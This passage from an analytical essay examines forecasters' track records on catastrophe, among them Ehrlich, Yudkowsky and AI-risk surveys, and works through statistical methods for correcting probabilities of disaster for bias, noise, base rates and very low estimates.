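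Ehrlich has no equally famous forecast that was too optimistic. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) concludes that none of his prophecies of doom came true, but a hostile obituary is an unlikely place to find his optimistic mistakes. Some of the criticism is also moral and doesn't belong in a forecasting record. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) attacks a scientific journal's tribute to him partly because he supported coercive sterilisation in India.

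### False alarms and ignored warnings

Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a false alarm about one danger is almost no evidence about an unrelated one. He was responding to a comparison between fears of AI and old fears of coffee, but he makes the same objection about overpopulation. People have also ignored real dangers for too long, including tobacco, lead in petrol and OxyContin. Anyone who cites false alarms as a reason for calm would have to show that they are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has. Claims that people are biased towards panic have the same problem, because someone can always propose an opposing bias towards ignoring danger.

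How much we can learn from Bailey's four failed warnings depends on how Bailey chose them. Suppose warnings like these come true either 20% or 5% of the time. Four picked at random would all fail 41% of the time at the 20% rate (0.8⁴) and 81% of the time at the 5% rate (0.95⁴), so four failures would favour the lower rate by about 2 to 1. If Bailey picked them because they failed, they favour neither rate.

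Alexander admits to having liked an argument of the same form from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. One failed reassurance is as weak a piece of evidence as one failed warning. Alexander also names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as cases in which prophecies of mass death came true, but he doesn't say who made the prophecies or how many like them failed.

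Alexander's second essay, on Astral Codex Ten, is about people who repeat a warning. In his example, someone warns that a new drug may be dangerous at 100 mg, then at 250 mg, then at 500 mg, and each dose is harmless. The people taking it decide that the person warning them is a fraud, try 1,000 mg and die. Alexander concludes that a warning of the form "this will happen eventually, and it may happen now" hasn't failed just because nothing happened this time.

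Readers objected that this assumes the danger is real, which is the point in dispute, and asked when someone whose warning is mistaken should give up. One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied with a calculation about someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen and thinks it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. The table adds the chance that the event will happen the following day.

| Days without the event | Chance that it will ever happen | Chance that it happens the next day |
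|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

After 900 days without the event, someone who warned of it should be a little less sure than at the start that it will ever happen, but should think it about nine times as likely to happen the next day. So the person who gave the warning and their critics can both have a point for most of the period.

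The calculation works only because the person giving the warning named a deadline. Alexander compares the problem to predicting Fidel Castro's death. If Castro had lived to 110, nobody should have concluded that he was immortal. That conclusion would have been more reasonable if he had lived to 150, because mortality tables show how long people live. A reader pointed out that no such table exists for a new drug or for AI, and that for AI it isn't obvious whether to count years, computing power or training data.

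People who warn of a catastrophe can make their record easier to judge by giving a probability for each step. If someone gives each of three doses a 5% chance of being fatal and none is, they lose little credibility, because their forecasts implied an 86% chance of that result. Someone who said 60% each time loses much more, because their forecasts implied only a 6% chance of it.

### Garfinkel's audit of Yudkowsky

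A record should matter more when the same person makes the new forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 he was saying that it almost certainly would. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserves no more weight than any other intelligent person's who has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel gave six examples from Yudkowsky's record, which he described as cherry-picked, and four of them involve a forecast.

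| Date | Yudkowsky's forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010, leading to human extinction by default | Did not happen | Too doomy |
| 2001 | His own small team builds an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Did not happen | Too optimistic about the team |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power builds an AI that suddenly transforms the world | Progress has needed vast computing power; the sudden jump is unresolved | Unclear |
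| Early 2010s | Roughly a 50% chance of doom from AI | Unresolved | Unknown |

Of Yudkowsky's two clear failures, one was too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. He expected one technology to kill everyone and hoped that his team would build another in time to prevent it. He now says that his early plans also didn't allow for how hard it is to make an AI safe, and thinks he was once too relaxed about AI. These examples are better evidence of overprecision than of a lean towards doom. Lowering all his estimates of danger would have made his early view of AI even more complacent.

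Defenders replied that the clearest failures date from when Yudkowsky was about 20, that he has disowned his work from those years, and that a critic could compile a similar list for any prominent thinker. Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds spend years trying to stop a technology they expect to kill everyone within a decade. He also thought the nanotechnology forecast was strikingly similar to the current one about AI.

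Garfinkel later said that he used the examples that came to mind first, having read old essays and mailing lists a few years earlier. He conceded that the post hadn't done enough to support its conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. A fair audit would also score other people's forecasts of the same things. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, better foresaw the importance of computing power and data, but he praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

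The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the whole method was wrong. He argued that people who open up a new field will have mixed records, and that many people with clean records have never predicted anything bold. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel replied that having an idea first doesn't make someone the best judge of its probability, and may even count against them, since people can be early because they are overconfident.

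Ngo also thought that halving Yudkowsky's confidence would rarely change a decision. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed. He pointed out that work to prevent a pandemic from causing extinction achieves nothing if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. If the chance of that is 50%, the work matters in one future out of two. If it is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the work matters in one out of 10,000. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would make it one in 20. The work is still ten times less likely to matter at 95% than at 50%, which makes a great difference to anyone dividing money between AI and pandemics.

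### Can anyone justify a probability of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. A forecaster might rely on past frequencies, a theory, or a record of skill. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use physics to estimate how large a catastrophic one would be. Extinction from AI has neither past cases nor a comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that skill at forecasting familiar events isn't enough, just as a good record on elections wouldn't be reason to believe someone's prediction of an imminent alien landing.

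They also claim that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to confidently tell the two apart by their Brier scores. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take around a hundred million.

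Those figures are for average scores. The signed error is a far more sensitive test because it can use the low forecasts alone. Events that the second forecaster puts at 1% happen 0.5% of the time on average, and about 2,600 independent forecasts of 1% would usually reveal the difference. If the true risks were one in a million, 300 such forecasts would be enough. Lee and colleagues detected this kind of exaggeration in language models tested on simulated games. The objection about skill is harder to answer, because a habit that shows up in forecasts about games or elections may not carry over to forecasts about AI extinction.

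Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates upwards. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by answering 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower one. But 0.5% is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs, so the scoring rule hasn't introduced a bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger, including that the field attracts people who already fear AI. They leave out reasons for underestimating it because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of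 proof. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, trusts superforecasters more than experts and puts the chance that the superforecasters are right about engineered pandemics at about three in four. Part of his case comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the less worried forecasters understood the arguments better. But people often assume that others agree with them, so anyone with an unusual view will tend to predict others'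 forecasts badly, whether or not the view is correct.

Clancy also points out that the participants most worried about AI were more pessimistic about unrelated dangers. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid or supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. He infers that the experts are too pessimistic, because gloomy people may be drawn to study catastrophes, while superforecasters who are too optimistic learn from their mistakes.

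However, the gap doesn't show which group is wrong. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the largest class of volcanic eruption occurs about once every 17,000 years, which implies a chance of roughly 0.5% by 2100. If one in three such eruptions killed a tenth of humanity, the risk from volcanoes alone would be about 0.15%, and the gloomier group would be nearly right.

He says himself that his evidence from track records is thin. In a 2014 report, experts gave ranges for the chance that various groups would carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. The low ends of those ranges add up to 1.2 expected attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the high ends to 5.4. There was apparently one attack, which fits the low estimates best. But if the midpoints were right and the attacks independent, there would still be about a 24% chance of one attack or none. In the 2022 tournament,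 accuracy on resolved questions showed no relation to estimates of long-run risk.

Combining more people's forecasts hasn't produced an agreed figure either. Forecasters on one Metaculus question put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3%. Another set of questions implied a 3.7% or 12.2% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, depending on how the site combined the forecasts. Those numbers are compatible only if some people would survive in more than nine in ten such collapses.

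In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected machines to match people at every task by 2047 but to be capable of replacing all human labour only by 2116. As a group, they gave a higher probability to extinction or similar ruin from loss of control over AI than from AI advances in general, even though the general category includes loss of control. People who reject these aggregate forecasts still have to decide what to do, and their own estimates usually have even less evidence behind them.

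### Nobody is left to score a correct forecast of extinction

Only survivors can score a forecast of human extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 75% chance of human extinction this century and a forecaster who correctly says 75%. Humanity survives on about 250 of them, and historians there find that their forecaster was 75 points too doomy. The forecasters were perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 planets, but those historians can't see the other 750. Humanity would therefore find that every past forecast of its extinction had failed, however good the forecasters were.

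Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk when nobody could have observed the alternative. Some argue that survivors can't learn anything from being alive, because they were bound to find themselves alive. Others argue that survival is still evidence, because it is more likely when the risk is low. The calculation that favoured a 5% estimate over Russell's by 3.8 to 1 depends on the second view.

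The same problem distorts incentives, since a forecaster who cares only about points should give extinction a 0% chance. Some Metaculus users have joked about doing this.

The survivor problem is much smaller for disasters that leave most people alive. If a famine killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could record it, so the problem can't be used to defend Ehrlich's famine forecasts. Researchers can also score forecasts of steps on the way to extinction, such as a war between two nuclear powers, because some people would usually survive them.

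### Being right about whether, and wrong about how bad

Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that calibration on yes/no questions can mislead when events vary enormously in size. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) gives the example of a trader who thinks the market is more likely to rise than to fall, yet worries more about a fall. The two are consistent if, for instance, the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, which gives an average loss of 2.3%.

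Taleb is mainly concerned with fat-tailed quantities, where a few extreme cases account for much of the total. A common model is the power law, in which the chance that a death toll exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is above 1 and the toll passes a threshold *K*, its average size is

*K* × α / (α − 1)

The table applies this to epidemics that kill more than a million people.

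| α | Average toll of epidemics above 1 million deaths |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 million |
| 2 | 2 million |
| 1.5 | 3 million |
| 1.1 | 11 million |

A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on whether an epidemic will kill more than a million people and still underestimate the average toll sevenfold by assuming that α is 3 when it is 1.1. The yes/no record would never show the mistake, because tolls of 1.1 million and 50 million both count as yes.

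This objection is much weaker for extinction, which either happens or doesn't and always kills everyone, than for a category such as "kills at least a tenth of humanity", which covers anything from 800 million to eight billion deaths.

Taleb also defends people who overestimate rare dangers such as tornadoes and botulism, arguing that they may be allowing for how severe these can be. That doesn't justify the overestimates in Lichtenstein and colleagues' study, because participants were estimating deaths per year, which already includes severity.

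### Which past domains are relevant

A reader of Astral Codex Ten remarked that people who argue by analogy should at least use close analogies. A past crisis is a close analogy for an unprecedented catastrophe if forecasters could make the same mistake about both for the same reason, over a similar time span and with a similar chance to learn from the results.

Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says that Ehrlich gave too much weight to population growth and too little to other factors. His failed predictions are therefore relevant to an AI forecast that projects continued growth in capabilities but assumes no progress in safety research, though not to one based on the difficulty of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers.

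The main errors in short-term forecasts differ from those in long-term ones. Superforecasters earned their title on short-term questions, which test how well people follow the news more than how well they judge slow changes in technology. Feedback can also correct a bias in one domain but not in another. Clancy is right that superforecasters learn when they are too optimistic about elections or wars, but they have had no more feedback about extinction than the experts have.

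The table compares some earlier records with a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

| Past record | Could the same mistake recur? | Time span | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmark scores | Yes for the pace of AI, not for its danger | Months to a few years | Quick |
| Yudkowsky on nanotechnology | Yes, if he is again too sure about a new technology | About 10 years | None before the deadline |
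| Ehrlich on famine | Only if the forecast neglects how people respond | Up to 18 years | Slow |
| Biological attacks, 2013–2022 | Partly, for deliberate misuse of AI | 10 years | Very little |
| Quarterly recession forecasts | Hardly | About a year | Quick |

A closer match would be forecasts, made five or ten years in advance, of AI accidents and attacks that kill tens or hundreds of people. They could suffer from the same misjudgements about technology and human response as forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe, and people would survive to score them.

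## How should a probability of catastrophe be corrected for mixed errors?

A listener who considers a forecaster's record relevant can use it to correct the forecast. If the record covers the same domain, the listener can remove the bias found there. If the domain is new, the listener should allow for bias in either direction, which slightly raises a low probability. If the errors look random, the listener should move the forecast towards a base rate, which usually lowers an alarming probability. If the risk has several stages, the listener can correct the probability of each stage using the forecaster's record for that stage.

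The table gives an example of each. These figures, like the others worked out below, are illustrative and don't estimate any real risk.

| What the listener knows | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in this domain happen at a third of the stated odds | Divide the odds by 3 | 20% | 8% |
| The domain is new, and past biases vary but average zero | Average over the possible biases | 1% or 10% | 1.6% or 13% |
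| The errors are mostly noise, and the base rate is 1% | Go halfway to the base rate | 10% | 3% |
| Two of the risk's three stages have known biases | Correct each stage separately | 2.4% | 2.3% |

### A domain with its own record

Suppose someone has given probabilities for many possible epidemics, and epidemics happened at a third of the stated odds. A forecast of 20% means odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). Dividing by 3 gives corrected odds of 0.083, or a probability of 7.7%. On the log-odds scale, this subtracts 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3.

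Subtracting percentage points would be simpler, but it can give impossible results. This forecaster was 12 points too high at 20%, and taking 12 points off a forecast of 5% would leave −7%. Dividing the odds by 3 turns 5% into 1.7% and 80% into 57%. A wrong base rate is also a reason to expect errors of this form. *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* (2026), which is about customers who leave without buying anything, points out that it can distort the odds by a roughly constant factor. By Bayes' rule, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so someone who starts with odds three times too high and reads all the evidence correctly will end with odds three times too high.

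The correction has to apply to the probability of the bad outcome. Guthrie and Franck (2023) note in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* that applying the same formula to the probability that an event won't happen gives a different answer. Suppose a forecaster who is too doomy gives a 20% chance of an epidemic. If a listener divides the odds of no epidemic by 3, the chance of no epidemic falls from 80% to 57%, and the chance of an epidemic rises from 20% to 43% when it should have fallen.

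Even a long record can support more than one correction. Guthrie and Franck adjusted a set of forecasts for a season of professional ice hockey. One adjusted set ranged from 26% to 78% and had a 99% probability of being well calibrated. Another ranged from 10% to 91% and had a 95% probability of being well calibrated. With a short record, a listener should first shrink the estimated bias to allow for luck. Correcting for half of the estimated bias, measured in log-odds, would turn the 20% forecast into 13% instead of 8%.

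Using one discount for every domain can be worse than making no correction. Suppose the same forecaster is too optimistic about wars, which happen at twice the stated odds. The table shows what different policies do to forecasts of 20%.

| Domain | Real chance | No correction | Epidemic discount on everything | Average discount on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 7.7% | 20% | 7.7% | 17% |
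| Wars | 33.3% | 20% | 7.7% | 17% |

Applying the epidemic discount to both domains makes the epidemic forecast exactly right but increases the error on wars from 13 points to 26. With equally many forecasts in each domain, the average squared error doubles. Averaging the two biases in log-odds gives a milder discount, which still does slightly worse than leaving the forecasts alone. The two real chances average 20.5%, so the original 20% is almost the best single number for both domains.

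### A new domain

Suppose the forecaster gives a 1% chance to a kind of disaster they have never forecast before. Their past biases average zero across domains but have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so the real odds typically differ from the stated odds by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction.

Equally likely errors upwards and downwards don't cancel out. If the forecast is 1% and the real odds are equally likely to be 2.7 times higher or 2.7 times lower, the chance is either 2.7% or 0.37%. The average is 1.5%, because the first possibility adds 1.7 points and the second removes only 0.6. Averaging over a full bell curve of possible biases gives 1.6%. The table shows the result for other forecasts and amounts of variation.

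| Standard deviation of past biases | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 13% | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

This calculation assumes that the bias in the new domain comes from the same distribution as the biases in earlier domains. It also assumes that this distribution is a bell curve in log-odds, and that the bias is as likely to be upward as downward whatever probability the forecaster states. Estimating the spread of the biases may be more realistic than guessing their direction, since overprecision seemed to carry over between tasks better than other kinds of overconfidence did, though this may have reflected how researchers asked the question.

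A probability needs no correction if the forecaster has already allowed for the uncertainty. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.37% or 2.7% should report the average, about 1.5%. A listener who averages again would raise that to about 2.4%, counting the same uncertainty twice. The listener can check by asking, "Is this your best guess, or have you averaged over the ways you might be wrong?"

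Uncertainty of this size also can't explain the largest disagreements about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Averaging over a bias with a standard deviation of 1 raises the lower figure only to about 0.6%.

### Errors that look like noise

Noise is error that doesn't favour either direction, as when a forecaster reacts to irrelevant news. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Bias, Information, Noise* with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads. One forecaster sees two results and believes they are the researcher's two tosses, but one is from an unrelated coin. The forecaster says 100% after seeing two heads and 0% otherwise.

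The forecasts average 25%, which is the true frequency of two heads, so they are unbiased. But when this forecaster says 100%, two heads come up only half the time, and when they say 0%, two heads come up one time in six. A listener who knows about the mistake should therefore change 100% to 50% and 0% to 17%. Both corrections move the forecast two-thirds of the way to the base rate of 25%.

In Satopää and colleagues' terms, the variation in the forecasts is one part information and two parts noise, so the listener keeps a third of each forecast's distance from the base rate. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) uses the same kind of rule on the log-odds scale, where it is

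corrected forecast = base rate + weight × (forecast − bias − base rate)

An overconfident expert gets a weight below 1. If a forecast of 10% has no bias, the base rate is 1% and the weight is a half, the correction moves the forecast halfway to the base rate in log-odds, which gives 3.2%. Moving it halfway in percentage points would give 5.5%, which is much closer to the forecast in relative terms.

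The formula removes the bias before pulling the forecast towards the base rate, and the order matters. If this forecaster also states odds three times too high, the correct probability is 1.9%. Pulling the forecast to 3.2% first and then dividing its odds by 3 gives 1.1%, which is too low because the pull has already removed half of the bias.

Noise seems to be a large part of ordinary forecasting error. Satopää and colleagues analysed a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments and found that training, teamwork and selecting talented people all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was designed to reduce bias.

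### Why the same 10% can go up or down

Averaging over an unknown bias raises a 10% forecast to 13%, while pulling the same forecast towards a 1% base rate lowers it to 3%. The results differ because the two corrections make different assumptions about what the listener knew before hearing the forecast.

The first correction assumes that the real log-odds are equally likely to be above or below the stated ones, which would be reasonable if the listener had no idea how common such disasters were. The second assumes that most risks of this kind are near 1% and that random errors push some forecasts up and others down. It lowers a forecast of 10%, because there are many more 1% risks than 30% risks, so the forecast is more likely to be an exaggerated small risk than an understated large one. It raises a forecast below the base rate, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

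The weight on the forecast comes from the same formula used to shrink a signed error, but the inputs here are the spread of real risks and the spread of the forecaster's errors, both measured as standard deviations in log-odds. If both are 1, the weight is a half. If real risks vary ten times as much as the errors, the weight is 0.99 and the forecast hardly moves towards the base rate. Averaging over an unknown bias is therefore the extreme case in which the base rate provides no information.

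Pulling the forecast toward the median risk leaves some uncertainty, which a listener should then average over. If both standard deviations are 1 and the median risk is 1%, the pull lowers a 10% forecast to 3.2%, and averaging raises it to 4.0%.

The best evidence for choosing between the corrections is how often events happened after earlier forecasts of about 10%. If about 13% of the events happened, the forecasts needed averaging, and if about 3% happened, they needed pulling in. Fifty independent forecasts of 10% would usually be enough to tell which. A listener who chose pulling in after three or fewer events, and averaging after four or more, would be right about 92% of the time in either case. Asking the same questions again some weeks later would also reveal noise.

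Forecasts may also be compressed, meaning too close to 50%. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) compared five groups of forecasters with different levels of expertise and found this underconfidence in all of them. It attributes this to forecasters starting at 50%, because they have no reason to say anything else when they know nothing about an event, and moving too little from there as they learn. Correcting for compression should lower both a 10% and a 0.1% forecast, whereas correcting for noise should raise a 0.1% forecast towards a base rate of 1%.

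For an entirely new kind of danger, nobody has 50 earlier forecasts to check, so the listener has to rely on the forecaster's record in other domains and decide whether any base rate applies.

### Where base rates of catastrophe come from

The simplest method is to count past catastrophes. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years, so the chance of one starting in a given year is about 2%. Larger disasters were rarer roughly in proportion to their size, which suggests a chance of about 0.2% a year for events that kill a tenth of humanity. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance is about 14%, which falls between the 2022 tournament's medians for a similar disaster, 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts.

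Even this count is uncertain. The recorded rate rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, for famines as well as wars, probably because people kept better records. Few such disasters have happened since about 1960, so counting only the period since then gives a much lower base rate. Someone who thinks great-power peace is ending might prefer to use the longer period.

A more elaborate method fits a curve to the sizes of past disasters. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used 395 epidemics that began between 1600 and 1945 to estimate the yearly chance of one at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. That chance ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% over the four centuries, because new outbreaks were much more frequent at some times than at others. At the recent rate, such an epidemic happens about once in 400 years. If new diseases emerge three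 times as often, as they might with further environmental change, it happens about once in 127 years, and the chance of at least one between 2026 and 2100 rises from 17% to 44%. But the paper left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so the curve describes diseases that medicine did not stop.

Researchers can also simulate disasters. *Global health 2050* describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics.

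There are no human extinctions to count, but there is a long record of survival. If the yearly risk is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies this formula to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the paper estimates that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

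They also tested whether the survivor problem undermines their upper bounds on the risk. In their main model, in which the ability to do science arises by chance, the bounds at most double. If the risk had been very high, most of the few survivors would have developed science early and would see a short past. The bounds fail only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

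Humanity's survival record is a useful check on the other methods. If the rule that larger disasters are proportionally rarer held all the way up to the death of 100% of humanity, extinction would have a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. Humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would then have been less than one in a hundred thousand trillion. The rule must therefore fail somewhere between the disasters of a bad century and extinction, so it can't give a reliable base rate for extinction.

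None of this gives a base rate for dangers our ancestors didn't face. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report a criticism that even the natural bound ignores how a natural disaster might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. They say researchers have to rely mainly on experts' subjective judgements for unprecedented technologies. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that newness alone is no reason to go far above the base rate, because people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. It adds that AI does share features with past causes of catastrophe, because it can copy itself like a pathogen and could coordinate and seek power like groups of people.

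The choice of base rate can matter as much as the forecast. Moving a 10% forecast halfway to the base rate in log-odds gives 1.0% if the base rate is 0.1%, 3.2% if it is 1%, and 5.5% if it is 3%. When people can defend base rates that far apart, the corrected probability should be given as a range.

### Very low probabilities

A very low stated probability is often too low, because a tiny mistake in the argument can outweigh the whole figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give an example in *Probing the Improbable*, in which a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure holds only if its argument is sound, so the total is

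P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure. The assumed error rate is not extreme, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

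One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. The same error rates hardly change a more ordinary forecast, such as 1%. If a second, independent argument supports the one in a billion figure, and each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion.

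*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure, so we need to ask how likely the reasoning is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

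Selection has a similar effect even when no argument is flawed. In *Irrational Exuberance*, James, Radchenko and Rava (2019) imagine a cautious investor who buys only bonds with an estimated 0.1% chance of default. The rating agency's estimates err in both directions but are correct on average for any given level of real risk. In their simulation, about 0.4% of the investor's bonds default, four times as many as expected, because the bonds with the lowest estimates are mostly ones whose risk the agency underestimated.

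The size of this effect depends on the other risks in the pool. James and colleagues spread the real probabilities evenly between 0 and 100%, so nearly all the bonds were riskier than 0.1%. If most had carried a 0.1% risk, there would have been fewer risky bonds to mistake for safe ones. Selection bias is therefore an effect of noise, and the remedy is again to move the estimate towards a base rate, which in this case is higher than the estimate.

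A similar bias affects anyone who chooses the safest-looking plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) call it "the optimizer's curse" and show that the option with the best estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three plans each have a real 1% chance of disaster, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The lowest of the three estimates averages 0.63%, so the chosen plan looks considerably safer than it is. A newspaper that instead reports the highest of the three will report 1.38% on average.

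Low forecasts can be too high as well as too low. James and colleagues studied the sports network ESPN's forecasts for 1,722 college football games and found that teams given less than a 2% chance of winning in the final minute won more often than forecast. But in the 2018 US midterm elections, favourites won more often than the website FiveThirtyEight had forecast. The recommended correction for one set of its forecasts raised 90% to 97%, so an outsider's 10% became 3%.

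### Correcting a risk stage by stage

Many people have a track record of forecasting the steps that might lead to human extinction, though not extinction itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins model the defences against extinction as three layers: prevention, response and resilience. A forecaster can estimate the chance that each layer fails.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a danger arises, a 40% chance that the response then fails, and a 20% chance that disaster follows. In the past, the dangers they forecast arose at twice the stated odds, while responses failed at half the stated odds.

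| Stage | Forecast | Correction | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger arises | 30% | Double the odds | 46% |
| The response fails | 40% | Halve the odds | 25% |
| Disaster follows | 20% | None | 20% |
| All three | 2.4% | | 2.3% |

The forecaster was badly wrong about two stages, but the errors almost cancel in the total. A listener who knew only about the first error would raise the total from 2.4% to 3.7%, and one who knew only about the second would lower it to 1.5%. Both would be less accurate than someone who left it unchanged. This combination of errors is plausible for AI, because forecasters have often underestimated its progress and may also underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster.

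The probability of each later stage has to be conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of danger. With the milder kind, the response fails 20% of the time, and 5% of those failures lead to disaster. With the worse kind, the figures are 60% and 35%. The averages are 40% and 20%, as in the table, but the total probability of disaster is 3.3%, not the 2.4% those averages would give. Most failed responses involve the worse danger, so once a response has failed, the chance of disaster is 27.5%. A record on ordinary crises won't show this, because it mostly contains the milder kind.

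Forecasters usually have no track record on the last stage, so a listener can only average over the possible biases in that estimate or use a base rate. Without a correction for that stage, the 2.3% is no more reliable than the 20% used to calculate it.

### Correcting twice

Forecasters may also check their own records and correct their bias themselves. Suppose the forecaster whose epidemics happened at a third of the stated odds notices the problem and now says 8% instead of 20%. A listener who still applies the old discount gets 2.7%, which is too optimistic because the forecaster has already removed the bias. Satopää and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational forecaster who knew their own bias and noise would remove both before answering, and that their model couldn't distinguish this person from someone who had never had either. The model can measure these errors only by assuming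 that forecasters are unaware of them.

Combining forecasts is also a correction. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) report that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If 16 forecasters make independent errors, the noise in their average has a sixteenth of the variance of one forecaster's noise. A weight of 0.5 for one forecaster therefore becomes 0.94 for the average, so a group forecast of 10% should move only to 8.8%, while a single forecaster's 10% should move to 3.2%. Real forecasters share sources and assumptions, so the corrected group forecast should fall somewhere between those two figures.

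Some averages need to be pushed away from the middle of the scale because random errors have pulled them towards it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that the median doesn't have this problem. Applying the same adjustment to medians, such as those from the 2022 tournament, would therefore correct an error that isn't there. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* expresses scepticism about such adjustments in general, because somebody has to choose how far to push, which gives analysts another number they can adjust to suit the data.

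The safest rule is to estimate a correction from the same kind of forecast it will be applied to. Past published group medians can correct a new one, because both reflect whatever the forecasters and organisers did before publication. Past forecasts by individuals can't reliably correct a group median.

### Keeping the cost out of the probability

People sometimes raise a probability because the outcome would be terrible. The severity of a disaster is a good reason to act at a lower probability, but it isn't evidence that the disaster is more likely.

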